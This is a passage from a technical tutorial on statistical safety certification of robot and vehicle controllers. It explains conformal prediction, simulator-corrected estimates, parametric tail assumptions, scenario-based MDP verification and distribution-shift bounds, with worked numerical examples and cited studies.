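2. Give each run a score that is higher the worse the model predicted it, such as the size of the error.
3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up. Call it q.
4. For a new field, predict the set of all outcomes whose score would be at most q.

With 19 runs and δ = 0.05, the position is 20 × 0.95 = 19, so q is the highest score. Suppose the 19 errors, in centimetres, are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10, 11, 12, 14, 15, 17, 19, 22, 26 and 31. Then q is 31 cm, and if the model predicts a closest approach of 80 cm in a new field, the interval runs from 49 to 111 cm.

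This works because, if the new run and the other 19 are exchangeable, the new run's score is equally likely to have any rank among the 20. The interval misses the outcome only if the new score is the highest, which has a probability of at most 1 in 20. *Conformal Prediction*, a review of the field by Zeni, Fontana and Vantini (2020), describes this argument about ranks as the core of the proof.

The 95% coverage doesn't depend on the quality of the model. A model that predicts two metres for every field would also achieve it, but its larger errors would make the intervals longer. But the engineers must not build the model from the calibration runs, because a model that had memorised them would produce intervals of zero length.

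The 95% is an average over calibration samples as well as new fields. A particular team's interval covers less than 90% of new fields if all 19 of its scores fall among the lowest 90% of possible scores. The probability is 0.9^19, or 13.5%, so about one team in seven gets such an interval. A team that uses the highest score needs 59 runs to be 95% confident that its own interval covers at least 95% of new fields. This follows from the formula for a clean record, with a score above q in place of a collision.

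### Knowledge in the score

Angelopoulos and Bates point out that the score contains almost everything the engineers know about the problem, and that it mainly determines whether the sets are useful. For example, suppose the model's errors follow a bell curve around zero. Their standard deviation is 5 cm in open fields, which make up 80% of all fields, and 20 cm in crowded ones. The engineers can divide each error by the standard deviation they expect in that field, which makes the intervals longer where they expect larger errors. With a large calibration sample, they get the following 95% intervals:

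| Expected standard deviation | Interval in open fields | Interval in crowded fields | Average length | Coverage in crowded fields |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal everywhere | ±23 cm | ±23 cm | 46 cm | 75% |
| 5 cm open, 20 cm crowded (correct) | ±10 cm | ±39 cm | 31 cm | 95% |
| 20 cm open, 5 cm crowded (reversed) | ±92 cm | ±23 cm | 156 cm | 75% |

Correct knowledge shortens the intervals by a third on average, and reversed knowledge makes them more than three times as long. Overall coverage is 95% in every row. The method guarantees only marginal coverage, not coverage within crowded fields.

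### A Bayesian density as the score

A Bayesian model produces a predictive density, a curve that is higher where the next outcome is more plausible. Engineers can use this density to measure how badly an outcome fits. Deliu and Liseo describe how to do this with full conformal prediction, which uses all the data both to update the model and to calibrate it.

For each possible outcome y of the next run, the engineers add y to their data as if it had already happened. They update the model with all n + 1 outcomes and compute the predictive density at each. With 19 earlier runs and 95% coverage, they keep y unless its density is the lowest of the 20. Because the update treats all 20 outcomes alike, the real next outcome is equally likely to have any rank, even if the prior is wrong. They have to repeat the update for every y they try, but many models have shortcuts.

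Suppose the engineers want to predict how far to the right of its planned line the vehicle will finish. These offsets follow a bell curve with a known standard deviation of 15 cm. The true mean is 0, but the engineers don't know this. In 19 runs they observe offsets between −30 and 30 cm, with an average of 0. They also have a prior for the mean from an older vehicle, to which they give as much weight as 20 further runs. A formula that Deliu and Liseo report for bell-curve models gives the conformal intervals in this table:

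| Prior for the mean offset | Bayesian interval | New runs it covers | Conformal interval | New runs it covers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | −30 to 30 cm | 96% | −33 to 33 cm | 97% |
| 0 cm (correct) | −30 to 30 cm | 95% | −32 to 32 cm | 96% |
| 60 cm (wrong) | 1 to 61 cm | 47% | −30 to 95 cm | 98% |

The wrong prior shifts the Bayesian interval so far, without changing its length, that it misses more than half of new runs. The conformal interval doubles in length because it has to account for both the prior and the runs that contradict it.

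The predictive density is also the best possible score for keeping prediction sets small on average. The statistician Peter Hoff proved, and Deliu and Liseo explain, that no other method with at least the same coverage under every distribution has a smaller expected set size, averaged over the model's distributions with the prior as weights. The result requires some technical conditions on the model, and each outcome's density must be computed from the other outcomes only.

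The average is over the prior, so if the prior is right, the sets are the smallest on average over many problems drawn from it. For a particular distribution, another method may give smaller sets. A plain Bayesian interval can also be shorter, as with the correct prior in the table (60 cm against 63 cm), because it doesn't have to be valid under every distribution.

Deliu and Liseo compared conformal and Bayesian intervals in simulations with 20 observations, each the number of successes in 20 attempts. The true success probability was 70% and the target coverage was 90%. With a neutral prior, the conformal intervals had no clear advantage over the Bayesian ones. With strong priors that contradicted the data, the Bayesian intervals' coverage fell below 90%. The conformal intervals became longer, but their coverage stayed above 90%. They were shortest when the prior's mean was near 70%.

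### What each interval loses

In *Efficiency of conformalized ridge regression*, Burnaev and Vovk (2018) calculated how much efficiency conformal intervals lose relative to Bayesian intervals when the Bayesian model is right. Ridge regression predicts an outcome as a weighted sum of inputs. Its Bayesian version assumes a bell-curve prior for the weights and bell-curve noise of known strength. If these assumptions hold, the Bayesian interval is the shortest with the right coverage given the data and the new case.

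Burnaev and Vovk proved that the difference between the ends of the conformal and Bayesian intervals shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. For 95% intervals, their formula gives this difference a standard deviation of 2.5 to 2.7 times that of the noise, divided by √n. If the noise has a standard deviation of 10 cm and the engineers have 1,000 runs, the Bayesian interval is about ±19.6 cm, and each end of the conformal interval is typically within 1 cm of the matching Bayesian end, inside or outside it. For 99% intervals the typical difference is larger, about 1.5 cm, because the conformal method places the ends using the few most extreme errors, whereas the bell-curve assumption lets the Bayesian method use all of them.

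The theorem requires a linear relationship and bell-curve noise, but it holds even if the prior for the weights is wrong, because with a fixed number of inputs the data eventually outweigh any such prior. The result therefore shows how much is lost, when there are many runs, by not relying on the bell curve, but it doesn't cover small samples, where the prior matters most.

Bayesian intervals can lose much more coverage if the model is wrong. Stanton, Maddox and Wilson (2023), in *Bayesian Optimization with Conformal Prediction Sets*, studied searches in which a Bayesian model of an unknown function chooses where to measure next. They used two test functions with 20 inputs and repeated each search 25 times. On a random subset of the existing data, the Bayesian sets had reasonable coverage. At the points the search chose, where it relies on its predictions, the Bayesian sets' coverage varied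 widely, while the conformal sets' coverage stayed close to the target.

In a smaller example with 27 measurements, the conformal and Bayesian sets had the same nominal level, but the conformal sets had noticeably better coverage where data were sparse. They were presumably wider there, since both kinds of set came from the same predictive density.

These results are experimental. The formal guarantee doesn't apply to such searches because each new point depends on earlier results, so the data are not exchangeable. Stanton and colleagues reweighted the data to correct for the difference between old and new points, but they had to estimate the weights. The data are also not exchangeable when engineers choose each test field after looking at the previous collisions.

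### Correcting a simulator with real trials

Simulated runs are cheap, so engineers might like to judge a controller by thousands of them. But if the simulated floor is too slippery, more runs only give a more precise estimate of the wrong number. In 2023 Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced prediction-powered inference, which corrects a large set of predictions with a small set of real measurements. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, apply it to robots as follows:

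1. Draw n + N environments i.i.d. and recreate each one in the simulator.
2. Run the controller in all of the simulated environments.
3. Choose n of the environments at random and run the real robot in these as well.
4. Add the average simulated score to the average gap, real score minus simulated score, over the n pairs.

Let μ be the real robot's true average score over the environment distribution, and s the simulated robot's. The average simulated score has expected value s and the average gap has expected value μ − s, so their sum is an unbiased estimate of μ for any simulator. The engineers have to finalize the simulator before they see the paired results. If they adjust it until it reproduces those results, the gaps will be too small.

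A simulator helps only if the gap varies less than the real score. If the engineers average the N additional simulations separately from the pairs, the variance of the estimate is

Var(real − simulated)/n + Var(simulated)/N

compared with Var(real)/n for real trials alone. As N grows, the second term disappears but the first remains. Even unlimited simulation therefore gives no shorter interval, apart from details of how the engineers compute it, unless Var(real − simulated) is below Var(real). If real and simulated scores vary equally, this requires a correlation above one half.

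Suppose the real vehicle crosses 89 of 100 fields without a collision. The engineers compare two simulators, and in each one the vehicle succeeds in 93% of 10,000 further fields.

| Result in the 100 paired fields | Simulator A | Simulator B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both succeed | 88 | 84 |
| Only the real vehicle succeeds | 1 | 5 |
| Only the simulated vehicle succeeds | 3 | 7 |
| Both fail | 8 | 4 |
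| Variance of the gap | 0.040 | 0.120 |
| Standard error of the estimate | 2.0 points | 3.5 points |

With both simulators, the average gap is −2 points and the corrected estimate is 91%. The 100 real trials alone have a variance of 0.098 and a standard error of 3.1 points. Adding simulator A gives about the same precision as 240 real trials. Simulator B has the same average success rate as A and agrees with reality in 88% of fields, but it mispredicts too many individual fields, so the engineers would do better without it.

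Simulators are least useful in this way for very safe controllers. If the simulated vehicle never fails, the estimate is the same as with real trials alone. If the simulated and real vehicles both complete the same 300 fields without a collision, the simulator could still miss real collisions in up to 1% of fields, at 95% confidence. The method therefore can't replace the three million runs needed to certify a failure rate of one in a million.

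### Sixty objects and a robot arm

Badithela and colleagues tested the method with a real robot arm and about 120 objects, most of them toy kitchen items. They made a 3D model of each object from a single photograph. For additional simulations, they used up to about 2,100 objects from an existing library. They scored each attempt to pick up and place an object from 0 to 1, with partial credit for a successful grasp.

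The researchers evaluated two controllers. One was a network trained on 200 demonstrations with a toy tomato, and the other was π0, a general-purpose robot model that they had fine-tuned on seven objects. Each analysis used 60 paired trials and 90% confidence, and they repeated it for 100 random selections of the pairs. They tested π0 once with four starting positions and once without the hardest one.

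| Controller | Correlation of real and simulated scores | Variance of real score | Variance of gap | Real trials saved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tomato network | 0.70 | 0.104 | 0.054 | over 25% |
| π0, four positions | 0.59 | 0.138 | 0.090 | over 20% |
| π0, three positions | −0.05 | 0.014 | 0.029 | none |

For the tomato network, 700 additional simulations reduced the average interval length from 0.187 to 0.160. They saved a smaller share of the trials than the nearly half suggested by the variance of the gap, which was about half that of the real score. This is partly because the intervals are valid for finite samples and have to allow for rare, large errors. A gap can lie between −1 and 1, twice the range of a score.

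With three starting positions, π0 had an average real score of 0.983. Its few real failures were almost unrelated to its failures in the simulator, so simulation didn't help. Engineers who suspect this in advance can use a hedged version of the method, which gives three quarters of the permitted error rate to the combined interval and one quarter to an interval from real trials alone, then keeps their overlap.

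A more serious concern is that the additional simulated objects came from a different source than the real ones, although the proof requires one distribution for both. In the test with four positions, π0 had an average simulated score of 0.820 on copies of the real objects and 0.772 on the library objects. The correction can't remove this difference, because it compares real objects only with their own copies. These averages give an estimate of about 0.78, but the real average score was 0.825. If the library objects are harder to handle, more simulation would only narrow the interval around the wrong value. Badithela and colleagues removed library objects that had no counterpart among the real ones, and note that no large collection of real objects with matching models exists yet.

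### Three sets of twenty trials

In *Beyond Binary Success*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used prediction-powered inference for a delicate grasping task. They built the simulation from a phone scan of the real scene, then ran three sets of 20 paired trials for each of two controllers, π0 and its successor π0.5.

The success rate for π0.5 ranged from 55% to 75% across the three sets of real trials. The correction reduced the standard deviation of the three estimates from 11.5 to 2.6 percentage points for π0.5, and from 5.8 to 2.9 points for π0. In one set, it raised the estimate for π0.5 from 55% to 66%, close to the 65% that the researchers measured in a larger number of real trials.

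Such a large improvement is surprising given the researchers' own counts. Simulation and reality disagreed in 19 of the 60 pairs for π0.5 and in 15 of 60 for π0. This gives the gap between them a variance of 0.31 for π0.5, compared with 0.22 for the real outcomes, and 0.25 for π0, compared with 0.24. The plain estimate should therefore vary slightly more than the success rate in the real trials. Three such estimates would be as close together as the published ones only about one time in twenty for each controller. Xu and colleagues may have used a different version of the estimate, and three sets are too few to measure its spread reliably regardless.

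### When a prediction decides what to do

Suppose the vehicle now enters a field only if the lower end of its conformal interval for the closest approach is above zero. If it enters and collides, the closest approach was zero, so the interval did not contain it. At 95% coverage, this happens in at most 5% of all fields, including those the vehicle refuses to enter. But if it enters only 10% of fields, up to half of its entries could end in a collision.

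Jin and Egami (2026), in *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees*, give a similar guarantee for decisions about people, such as whether a patient should receive a drug. A rule that maximises the average benefit would treat everyone if a treatment helped 60% of people and harmed the other 40% equally badly. Jin and Egami instead limit the probability of harm:

Pr[ the rule treats the person, and the person would have fared better without treatment ] ≤ δ

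As with the vehicle, the limit applies to the share of people harmed among everyone assessed under the rule, so the share among those treated can be higher.

Nobody can observe this harm, because each person in the data either received the treatment or did not. If outcomes are either good or bad, the data still limit how common harm can be. The treatment can have harmed a treated person only if their outcome was bad, and it could harm an untreated person only if their outcome was good. Jin and Egami use observable substitutes for harm to compute a conformal p-value, which is small when the new person looks unlike people whom the treatment may harm. The rule treats the person only if the p-value is at most δ. In a randomised experiment, the guarantee holds for any sample size, even if the model of the outcomes is poor. With a good model, the rule can treat more people within the same limit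 on harm.

Several assumptions remain even so:

- The new person comes from the same population as the people in the data, independently of them.
- Among people with the same recorded characteristics, who received the treatment had nothing to do with how they would fare with or without it. Randomisation ensures this, but analysts of ordinary hospital records have to argue for it.
- One person's treatment doesn't affect another person's outcome.
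- The outcome has only two possible values.

If the analysts have to estimate each person's probability of receiving the treatment, the guarantee holds only approximately, in large samples, and only if the estimates of either these probabilities or the outcomes approach the truth as the data grow.

A guarantee for a robot that acts on its predictions needs similar assumptions. Runs at full speed don't show what would have happened if the vehicle had braked, so engineers need data from both actions to certify a braking rule. If the vehicle pushes cylinders aside as it drives, each run changes the field for the next, so the runs are no longer independent draws from one distribution.

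## Assuming a form for the environment distribution or a limit on its change

Conformal prediction and the corrected simulator estimates need exchangeable or independent runs, but they work for any distribution of environments. Engineers can get a much stronger guarantee from the same runs if they assume a form for the distribution. They can also certify a vehicle for environments they have not sampled if they assume a limit on how much these differ from the sampled ones. Either guarantee can be false if the assumption behind it is false.

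### A hundred safety margins

Suppose the engineers record each run's safety margin, which is how much further the vehicle could have drifted sideways before touching a cylinder. The margin is negative if the vehicle collides. In 100 runs, the average margin is 1.0 metre, the standard deviation is 0.25 metres, and there are no collisions.

The clean-record formula gives a 95% upper bound of 3.0% on the collision rate. It does not use the margins, so a vehicle that cleared every cylinder by a millimetre would get the same bound.

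To use the margins, the engineers can assume a parametric family. This is a set of distributions that share one formula and differ only in a few numbers, called parameters. Bell curves, or Gaussian distributions, are such a family, with the mean and the standard deviation as parameters. If the margins are Gaussian, the engineers can calculate as follows:

1. A collision requires a margin 1.0 / 0.25 = 4 standard deviations below the mean. If both estimates were exact, this would happen in 0.003% of runs.
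2. The estimates come from only 100 runs. Allowing for their error, the mean is at least 3.49 standard deviations above zero, with 95% confidence.
3. A Gaussian variable falls more than 3.49 standard deviations below its mean with a probability of 0.024%.

The bound is therefore 0.024% instead of 3.0%. To reach it from a clean record alone, the engineers would need more than 12,000 runs.

Very little of this improvement comes from the measured mean and standard deviation. The next table shows how high the collision rate could be under different assumptions. In the middle three rows, the engineers know the true mean and standard deviation exactly.

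| Assumption about the margins | Upper bound on the collision rate |
| --- | --- |
| None, 100 runs without a collision | 3.0% |
| True mean and standard deviation known, any shape | 5.9% |
| The same, with a single peak | 2.6% |
| The same, Gaussian | 0.003% |
| Gaussian, mean and standard deviation estimated from 100 runs | 0.024% |

Without the assumption of a Gaussian shape, even exact knowledge of the mean and standard deviation gives a guarantee only about as strong as the one from the clean record. The lowest of 100 margins from this Gaussian distribution would typically be around 37 centimetres. The engineers have no data near zero, which is the part of the distribution that matters, and they rely on the Gaussian formula to describe it.

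### When the tail has another shape

Suppose the margins actually follow a Student t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, scaled to the same mean and standard deviation. This distribution is also symmetric with a single peak, but extreme values are more common. The true collision rate is 0.31%, or 13 times the Gaussian bound. A vehicle with this rate completes 100 runs without a collision 73% of the time.

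Or suppose the margins are Gaussian except in one rare type of field, which contains a glossy column that the depth sensor can't detect. These fields make up 0.5% of the total, and the vehicle always crashes in them. A sample of 100 runs includes none of them with probability 0.995^100, or 61%. Whenever that happens, the engineers report a bound of about 0.02%, although the vehicle fails in at least 0.5% of fields. The bound is supposed to be wrong for at most 5% of samples. The distribution-free bound of 3.0% is correct in both examples.

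Engineers sometimes justify assuming a Gaussian shape by the central limit theorem, under which the sum of many small independent effects is approximately Gaussian. The approximation is good near the centre but can be poor far from it. Suppose the vehicle loses margin through 30 independent small delays, each with an exponential distribution (short delays are common and long ones increasingly rare). The probability that their sum exceeds its mean by more than four standard deviations is 0.039%, about 12 times the Gaussian value.

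### What a test of shape can detect

The engineers could first test whether the margins look Gaussian by checking for any margin more than 3.5 standard deviations from the mean. If the mean and standard deviation are known, 100 Gaussian margins include such a value about 5% of the time, and 100 margins from the Student t distribution include one about 60% of the time. The test has a fair chance of exposing the heavier tails because they also produce unusual values on the safe side of the mean.

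No test can detect the glossy columns if the sample contains none, because the other margins really are Gaussian. If engineers use a test that wrongly rejects 5% of Gaussian samples and rely on the Gaussian bound whenever a sample passes, they will still report a false bound in about 58% of repeats. They need about 600 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one glossy column. After 600 runs without a collision, the clean-record formula gives a bound of 0.5% without any assumption about the distribution's shape.

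Tests of shape also become stricter as the sample grows. With 100,000 runs, a test may reject the Gaussian family because of a slight asymmetry near the centre that hardly affects the collision rate. Justifying trust in the formula near zero requires something other than these tests, such as an understanding of how collisions happen.

### Environments described by a few numbers

Assuming a parametric form for each environment is less risky if the distribution over the parameters can be anything. Researchers who study this setting usually describe an environment as a Markov decision process. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chi, Chen and Wei, 2025) defines this as a set of states, actions and rewards, together with the probability of moving from one state to another under each action. For a drone, the states could be cells of a three-dimensional grid and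 the actions could be flight directions.

In a parametric Markov decision process, the transition probabilities depend on parameters such as wind strength. An *uncertain* parametric process adds a probability distribution over these parameters. Fixing the parameters gives an ordinary Markov decision process, so each day's weather determines one environment, drawn from a distribution that need not be known.

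Badings, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2021), in *Scenario-Based Verification of Uncertain Parametric MDPs*, study a drone that has to carry a load across a valley. The wind pushes it one cell off course with a probability that depends on the weather, and one version of the problem has 900 random parameters. The researchers draw N weather conditions and use a computer to find the highest achievable probability of a successful flight in each. Suppose the lowest of these N values is 0.9. Then with confidence 1 − δ, a flight can succeed with probability at least 0.9 in at least a share

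δ^(1/N)

of all weather conditions. For N = 100 and δ = 0.01, this share is 95.5%.

The result comes from the scenario approach, which replaces a requirement on infinitely many cases with the same requirement on a random sample. In this simple case it leads to the clean-record formula again, except that a condition worse than all the sampled ones takes the place of a collision. The required sample size therefore doesn't grow with the number of states or parameters.

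Engineers can also fix the required success probability in advance and count the sampled conditions that fall short of it. If 20 of 100 fall short, Badings and colleagues' theorem guarantees with 99% confidence that at least 62.2% of conditions meet the requirement. The Clopper–Pearson bound also applies, because each sampled condition either meets the fixed requirement or doesn't, and it gives about 69% for the same counts.

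The guarantee describes what the drone can achieve in each weather condition if it follows a strategy chosen for that condition's parameters, so someone has to measure the weather before take-off. It also assumes that the grid model is exact. If real gusts push the drone two cells off course, the computed success probabilities can be too high, no matter how many conditions the engineers sample.

### One controller for unknown wind

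A drone that can't measure the wind needs one controller for all conditions. In *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments*, Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2024) certify such a controller using only observed flights, without knowing the parameters even for the sampled environments.

1. Split the sampled environments into a training set and a verification set, and learn a controller from the training set by any method.
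2. In each verification environment, count how often each action led from one state to another. Turn every frequency into a confidence interval, dividing the permitted error rate among all unknown transitions.
3. Compute the controller's performance for the worst combination of probabilities within these intervals. This gives a lower bound on its performance in that environment.
4. Take the lowest of these bounds as the guaranteed performance, and use an extended scenario theorem to limit the share of new environments where the controller does worse.

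In the drone experiment, the researchers used 300 environments for training and 300 for verification, with up to a million flights in each. They guaranteed, with 99% confidence, that the drone would succeed with a probability of at least 71.0% in all but 2.7% of wind conditions. The true success probability in the worst verification environment was 71.1%, and it fell below 71.0% in only 0.3% of new conditions.

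One extremely windy environment can determine the whole guarantee, so the theorem allows engineers to discard the k worst environments in exchange for a higher limit on the share of exceptions. Discarding the ten worst can raise the guaranteed performance, but it increases the limit from 2.7% to 7.5%. The measured share rose from 0.3% to 5.7%, which was closer to the limit.

Engineers can use knowledge about the parameters in step 2. If the same gust probability applies in many cells, they can pool the counts from those cells, which Schnitzer and colleagues call parameter tying. Suppose gusts occur in 20% of 200 observations in each of 50 cells. A 95% interval for one cell is about ±5.5 percentage points, while the pooled interval is about ±0.8 points. But if one cell lies in a narrow part of the valley where the true probability is 30%, the pooled interval excludes the true value for that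 cell, and the guarantee on the drone's performance can then be false.

The counts in step 2 also rely on the Markov property, which means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. Gusts that last several steps violate this property if the state doesn't include the wind. Engineers who doubt the model can replace steps 2 and 3 with a count of successful flights in each environment, as in the later certificate for multi-task reinforcement learning.

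### Uncertainty that varies from state to state

A parametric form also prevents unrealistic worst cases. *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (2026) defines an uncertain Markov decision process as one whose transition probabilities are known only to lie in a given set. Planning for the worst case in that set is easiest to compute if each state has its own set. But then the worst case may include a wind that blows from the left in one cell and from the right in the next, always towards the nearest obstacle. Badings and colleagues point out that such calculations can be too pessimistic, because the same weather affects the whole valley.

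If the set contains the true process with probability at least 1 − β, the controller's worst-case performance within the set is a valid guarantee with the same probability. *Efficient Solution and Learning of Robust Factored MDPs* (2025) proves this for systems whose state consists of several variables, and notes that the computation must not miss the worst case. Some earlier methods only approximated the worst case and could overestimate performance, so they lost the guarantee even when the set contained the true process.

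### A limit on how far the environments may change

All these guarantees assume that future environments come from the sampled distribution D. If the vehicle's environments will come from a different distribution D′, engineers can assume that D′ lies within a stated distance of D and certify the controller for the worst distribution within that distance. Majumdar and colleagues do this for their PAC-Bayes bound by assuming that KL(D′‖D) is at most B.

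Their proof uses Donsker and Varadhan's inequality a second time. In the ordinary PAC-Bayes bound, the inequality replaces the reference distribution over controllers with the learned one. Here it replaces the old distribution over environments with the new one:

expected cost under D′ ≤ B + log( average of e^cost under D )

The engineers can't observe the average on the right, but they can bound it with the ordinary theorem, because rescaling e^cost gives another cost between 0 and 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, for every D′ within the radius and every learned distribution P:

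expected cost under D′ ≤ B + log( A + (e − 1) × √( (KL(P‖P₀) + log(2√N/δ)) / 2N ) )

where A is the average of e^cost in the N sampled environments, for controllers drawn from P.

As with the ordinary bound, inverting the KL divergence gives a better result. The engineers first find the highest expected cost b under D that is compatible with the sample. They then find the highest cost b′ with kl(b′‖b) ≤ B. The data-processing inequality justifies the second step, since a fixed rule reduces each environment to a collision or a success.

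### Wider cylinders

Majumdar and colleagues tested the robust bound on their simulated vehicle with new obstacle fields. The cylindrical obstacles in each field all had the same radius, between 0.1 and 1.1 metres. Small radii were more common in the sampled fields, while every radius was equally likely in the new fields. The average radius was 11 centimetres larger in the new fields, a difference equal to 41% of the vehicle's radius. The KL divergence between the two distributions was 0.0819. A bell curve shifted by 0.4 standard deviations has about the same divergence from the original.

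The last column of the table gives the ordinary bound that the researchers obtained when they sampled the new fields directly.

| Sampled environments | Robust bound for the new fields | Measured cost in the new fields | Ordinary bound from new fields |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 500 | 0.276 | 0.081 | 0.170 |
| 1,000 | 0.238 | 0.080 | 0.138 |
| 5,000 | 0.197 | 0.082 | 0.110 |
| 10,000 | 0.185 | 0.080 | 0.096 |

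With 5,000 fields from the old distribution, the vehicle is guaranteed to succeed in at least 80.3% of the new fields and actually succeeds in about 91.8%. More data can't close most of this gap. The vehicle's collision rate in the old fields was about 5.4%. Even if the engineers knew this rate exactly, the worst distribution within the radius would raise it to about 16.7% by tripling the share of fields in which the vehicle collides. The real change in radii was much less harmful, but the bound must cover every change of that size. For the same reason, 500 fields from the new distribution gave a better guarantee than 10,000 from the old one.

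Ignoring the change would have been worse. The ordinary bound from 5,000 old fields was 0.070, but even controllers trained on the new fields collided in about 8% of them, so a claim of at most 7.0% for the new fields would almost certainly have been false. The ordinary bound from 500 old fields was 0.107, which would probably have been true in the new fields too. A bound from a small sample can be loose enough to stay true after the environments change, and may become false only when more data tighten it.

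### Balls around the data

Robust Markov decision processes use similar balls, called ambiguity sets, to deal with sampling error. *Data-driven robust Markov decision processes on Borel spaces* (Ramani, 2026) considers a system with random disturbances, such as gusts, whose distribution is unknown. Engineers record N disturbances, draw a ball around the observed frequencies, and choose the controller with the lowest cost under the worst distribution in the ball.

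Ramani proves that with a suitable radius for the ball, this worst-case cost is an upper bound on the controller's true cost with high probability. The proof holds for several measures of distance, including the KL divergence. As the sample grows, the engineers can shrink the ball, and the worst-case cost approaches the lowest cost any controller could achieve.

Treating the observed frequencies as exact doesn't give the same protection. Ramani constructs an example in which, above a certain confidence level, the cost computed this way is not a valid upper bound for any finite sample size. Optimisation makes the problem worse in practice, because it tends to select controllers that happen to suit the recorded disturbances.

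This method derives its radius from statistics, while the robust PAC-Bayes bound takes its radius from an assumption about the future. For example, if gusts occurred in 100 of 1,000 independent flights, their true probability is at most 11.7% at 95% confidence, so a radius of 1.7 percentage points covers the sampling error. A larger sample would allow a smaller radius, but if the climate changes and gusts occur in 15% of next year's flights, more data from this year can't reveal that change. Ramani's bound on the loss from using a controller under a new distribution similarly has one part that typically vanishes as the sample grows and another that measures the mismatch and remains.

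### Where the radius comes from

Majumdar and colleagues knew the divergence between the old and new fields because they had chosen both distributions. They also argue that specifying a distribution over all the environments a robot may meet is unrealistic. Engineers who state a radius don't need to specify the whole distribution, but they still claim to know something about how the old and new distributions compare. In *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates*, Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2026) raise a related objection to conformal methods based on ambiguity sets, because these methods require exact knowledge of the set.

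No sample from the new environments can put a distribution-free upper limit on the KL divergence. Suppose one new field in 100,000 contains a glass column and no old field does. The KL divergence is then infinite, but a sample of 10,000 new fields has a 90% chance of containing no glass column. Engineers who have a sample from the new distribution can usually certify the vehicle on it directly anyway.

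Other measures of distance are less sensitive to rare new environments. The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. In the example with glass columns, it may be as small as 1 in 100,000, and the expected cost can't rise by more than this distance. For larger changes, the KL divergence can give a better guarantee. For example, the two distributions of cylinder radii have a total variation distance of about 0.15. Adding this to the ordinary bound of 0.070 gives 0.22, while the robust bound based on the KL divergence is 0.197.

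The engineers can use earlier changes to help justify a choice of radius. If they have measured how much the fields changed in each of the last 19 years, and the next change is exchangeable with those, it will exceed the largest of them with a probability of at most 5%. This is the rank argument from conformal prediction, with each year as one data point. It assumes that changes follow a stable pattern, which is weaker than assuming that nothing changes. The engineers also have to allow for errors in measuring the earlier changes.

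They can also leave the radius open and report how much change the vehicle could tolerate. Suppose a collision rate of up to 15% is acceptable and the ordinary bound is 7.0%. The requirement then holds for every new distribution whose KL divergence from the original is at most 0.038, which is about the same as shifting a bell curve by a little more than a quarter of its standard deviation. This result doesn't depend on a guess about the future, but whoever uses the vehicle in a new place still has to judge whether the change there is within that limit.

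### When a new controller changes the data

Changing the controller can change the data even when the environments stay the same. This matters when engineers use measurements taken along the vehicle's path to adjust the controller, because the adjustment changes the path. It doesn't affect a guarantee based on tests of one fixed controller in whole environments.

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues study controllers that rely on an imperfect model of how a system moves. The controller chooses commands that would be safe even if the model's predicted velocity were wrong by a margin r. Engineers can set r by conformal prediction. They run the system, record the model's largest error in each run, and choose r to cover that error in 90% of runs. But changing r changes the controller's commands, and the model may be less accurate for the new commands.

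This fails completely in one constructed example. A cart on a track starts between positions 0 and 1 and must not go below 0. In the model, its velocity equals the command u, but its real velocity is −(1 + x)u, where x is its position, so it moves in the opposite direction to the one the model predicts.

During calibration, the controller always gives the command −0.3, the cart moves away from the edge, and every run is safe. The model's largest error is at most 1.34 in 90% of two-second runs, so the engineers set r to 1.34. To protect the cart against an error of this size, the new controller commands a strong movement away from the edge, but this command actually drives the cart over it. The conformal bound holds only for the controller that produced the calibration data. With the new controller, the model's error exceeds 1.34 in every run, and every run is unsafe.

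The researchers' solution is to limit how much the error can change when the reserve changes. They assume a constant κ such that changing the reserve from r to r′ changes the largest error in any run by at most κ × |r′ − r|. The engineers then proceed in rounds:

1. Run the current controller, which has reserve r, from new random starting points.
2. Use conformal prediction to find a bound q on the model's error under this controller.
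3. Choose the smallest new reserve r′ with r′ ≥ q + κ × |r′ − r|.
4. Build the next controller with reserve r′ and repeat.

Suppose κ is 0.3, the current reserve is 20 cm/s and the measured bound is 15 cm/s. Step 3 sets the new reserve to 16.2 cm/s rather than 15, because lowering the reserve by 3.8 cm/s can raise the error by at most 1.2 cm/s. With high confidence over the calibration sample, the new reserve covers the model's error in at least the required share of runs. This guarantee requires no runs of the new controller.

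The method's reliability depends on the value used for κ. If the true constant in this example is 0.6, the error bound can rise to 17.3 cm/s, and the reserve of 16.2 cm/s is too small. Engineers can derive κ from limits on how sharply the system, the model and the controller react to small changes, but the result can grow exponentially with the length of a run and may be too large to use for long runs. Engineers can also estimate the system's sensitivity from data and add the probability of a mistaken estimate to the permitted error rate. The reserve provably settles close to a fixed value if κ is below one third and the calibration errors stay small.

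The researchers simulated a vehicle in a maze with 17 round obstacles, using κ = 0.3 and 200 calibration runs per round. The reserve was supposed to cover the model's error in at least 90% of runs.

| Method | Share of runs in which the reserve covered the error |
| --- | --- |
| Calibrate once and keep the reserve | 66.8% |
| Adopt the latest measured bound in every round | 87.2% |
| Allow for the effect of the change | 99.8% |

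The first two methods missed the target, and the third far exceeded it, which suggests that its reserve was larger than necessary. All three kept the vehicle away from the obstacles in every run, so in this experiment they differed in the validity of the error bound but not in safety. In a second experiment, with a pendulum, calibrating once worked well.

Engineers can avoid assuming κ by holding the new controller fixed and calibrating again with fresh runs. If the controller's reserve covers the newly measured bound, they can keep it, and the guarantee assumes only that the runs are independent. But those runs use a controller that has no guarantee yet, and in the cart example every run would have ended over the edge.

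## Assuming structure in the unknown system

If a failed test can destroy the machine, as in the cart example, engineers need evidence that a controller is safe before they try it. This evidence has to come from runs of other controllers, so engineers must assume something about how the outcome changes with the controller's settings.

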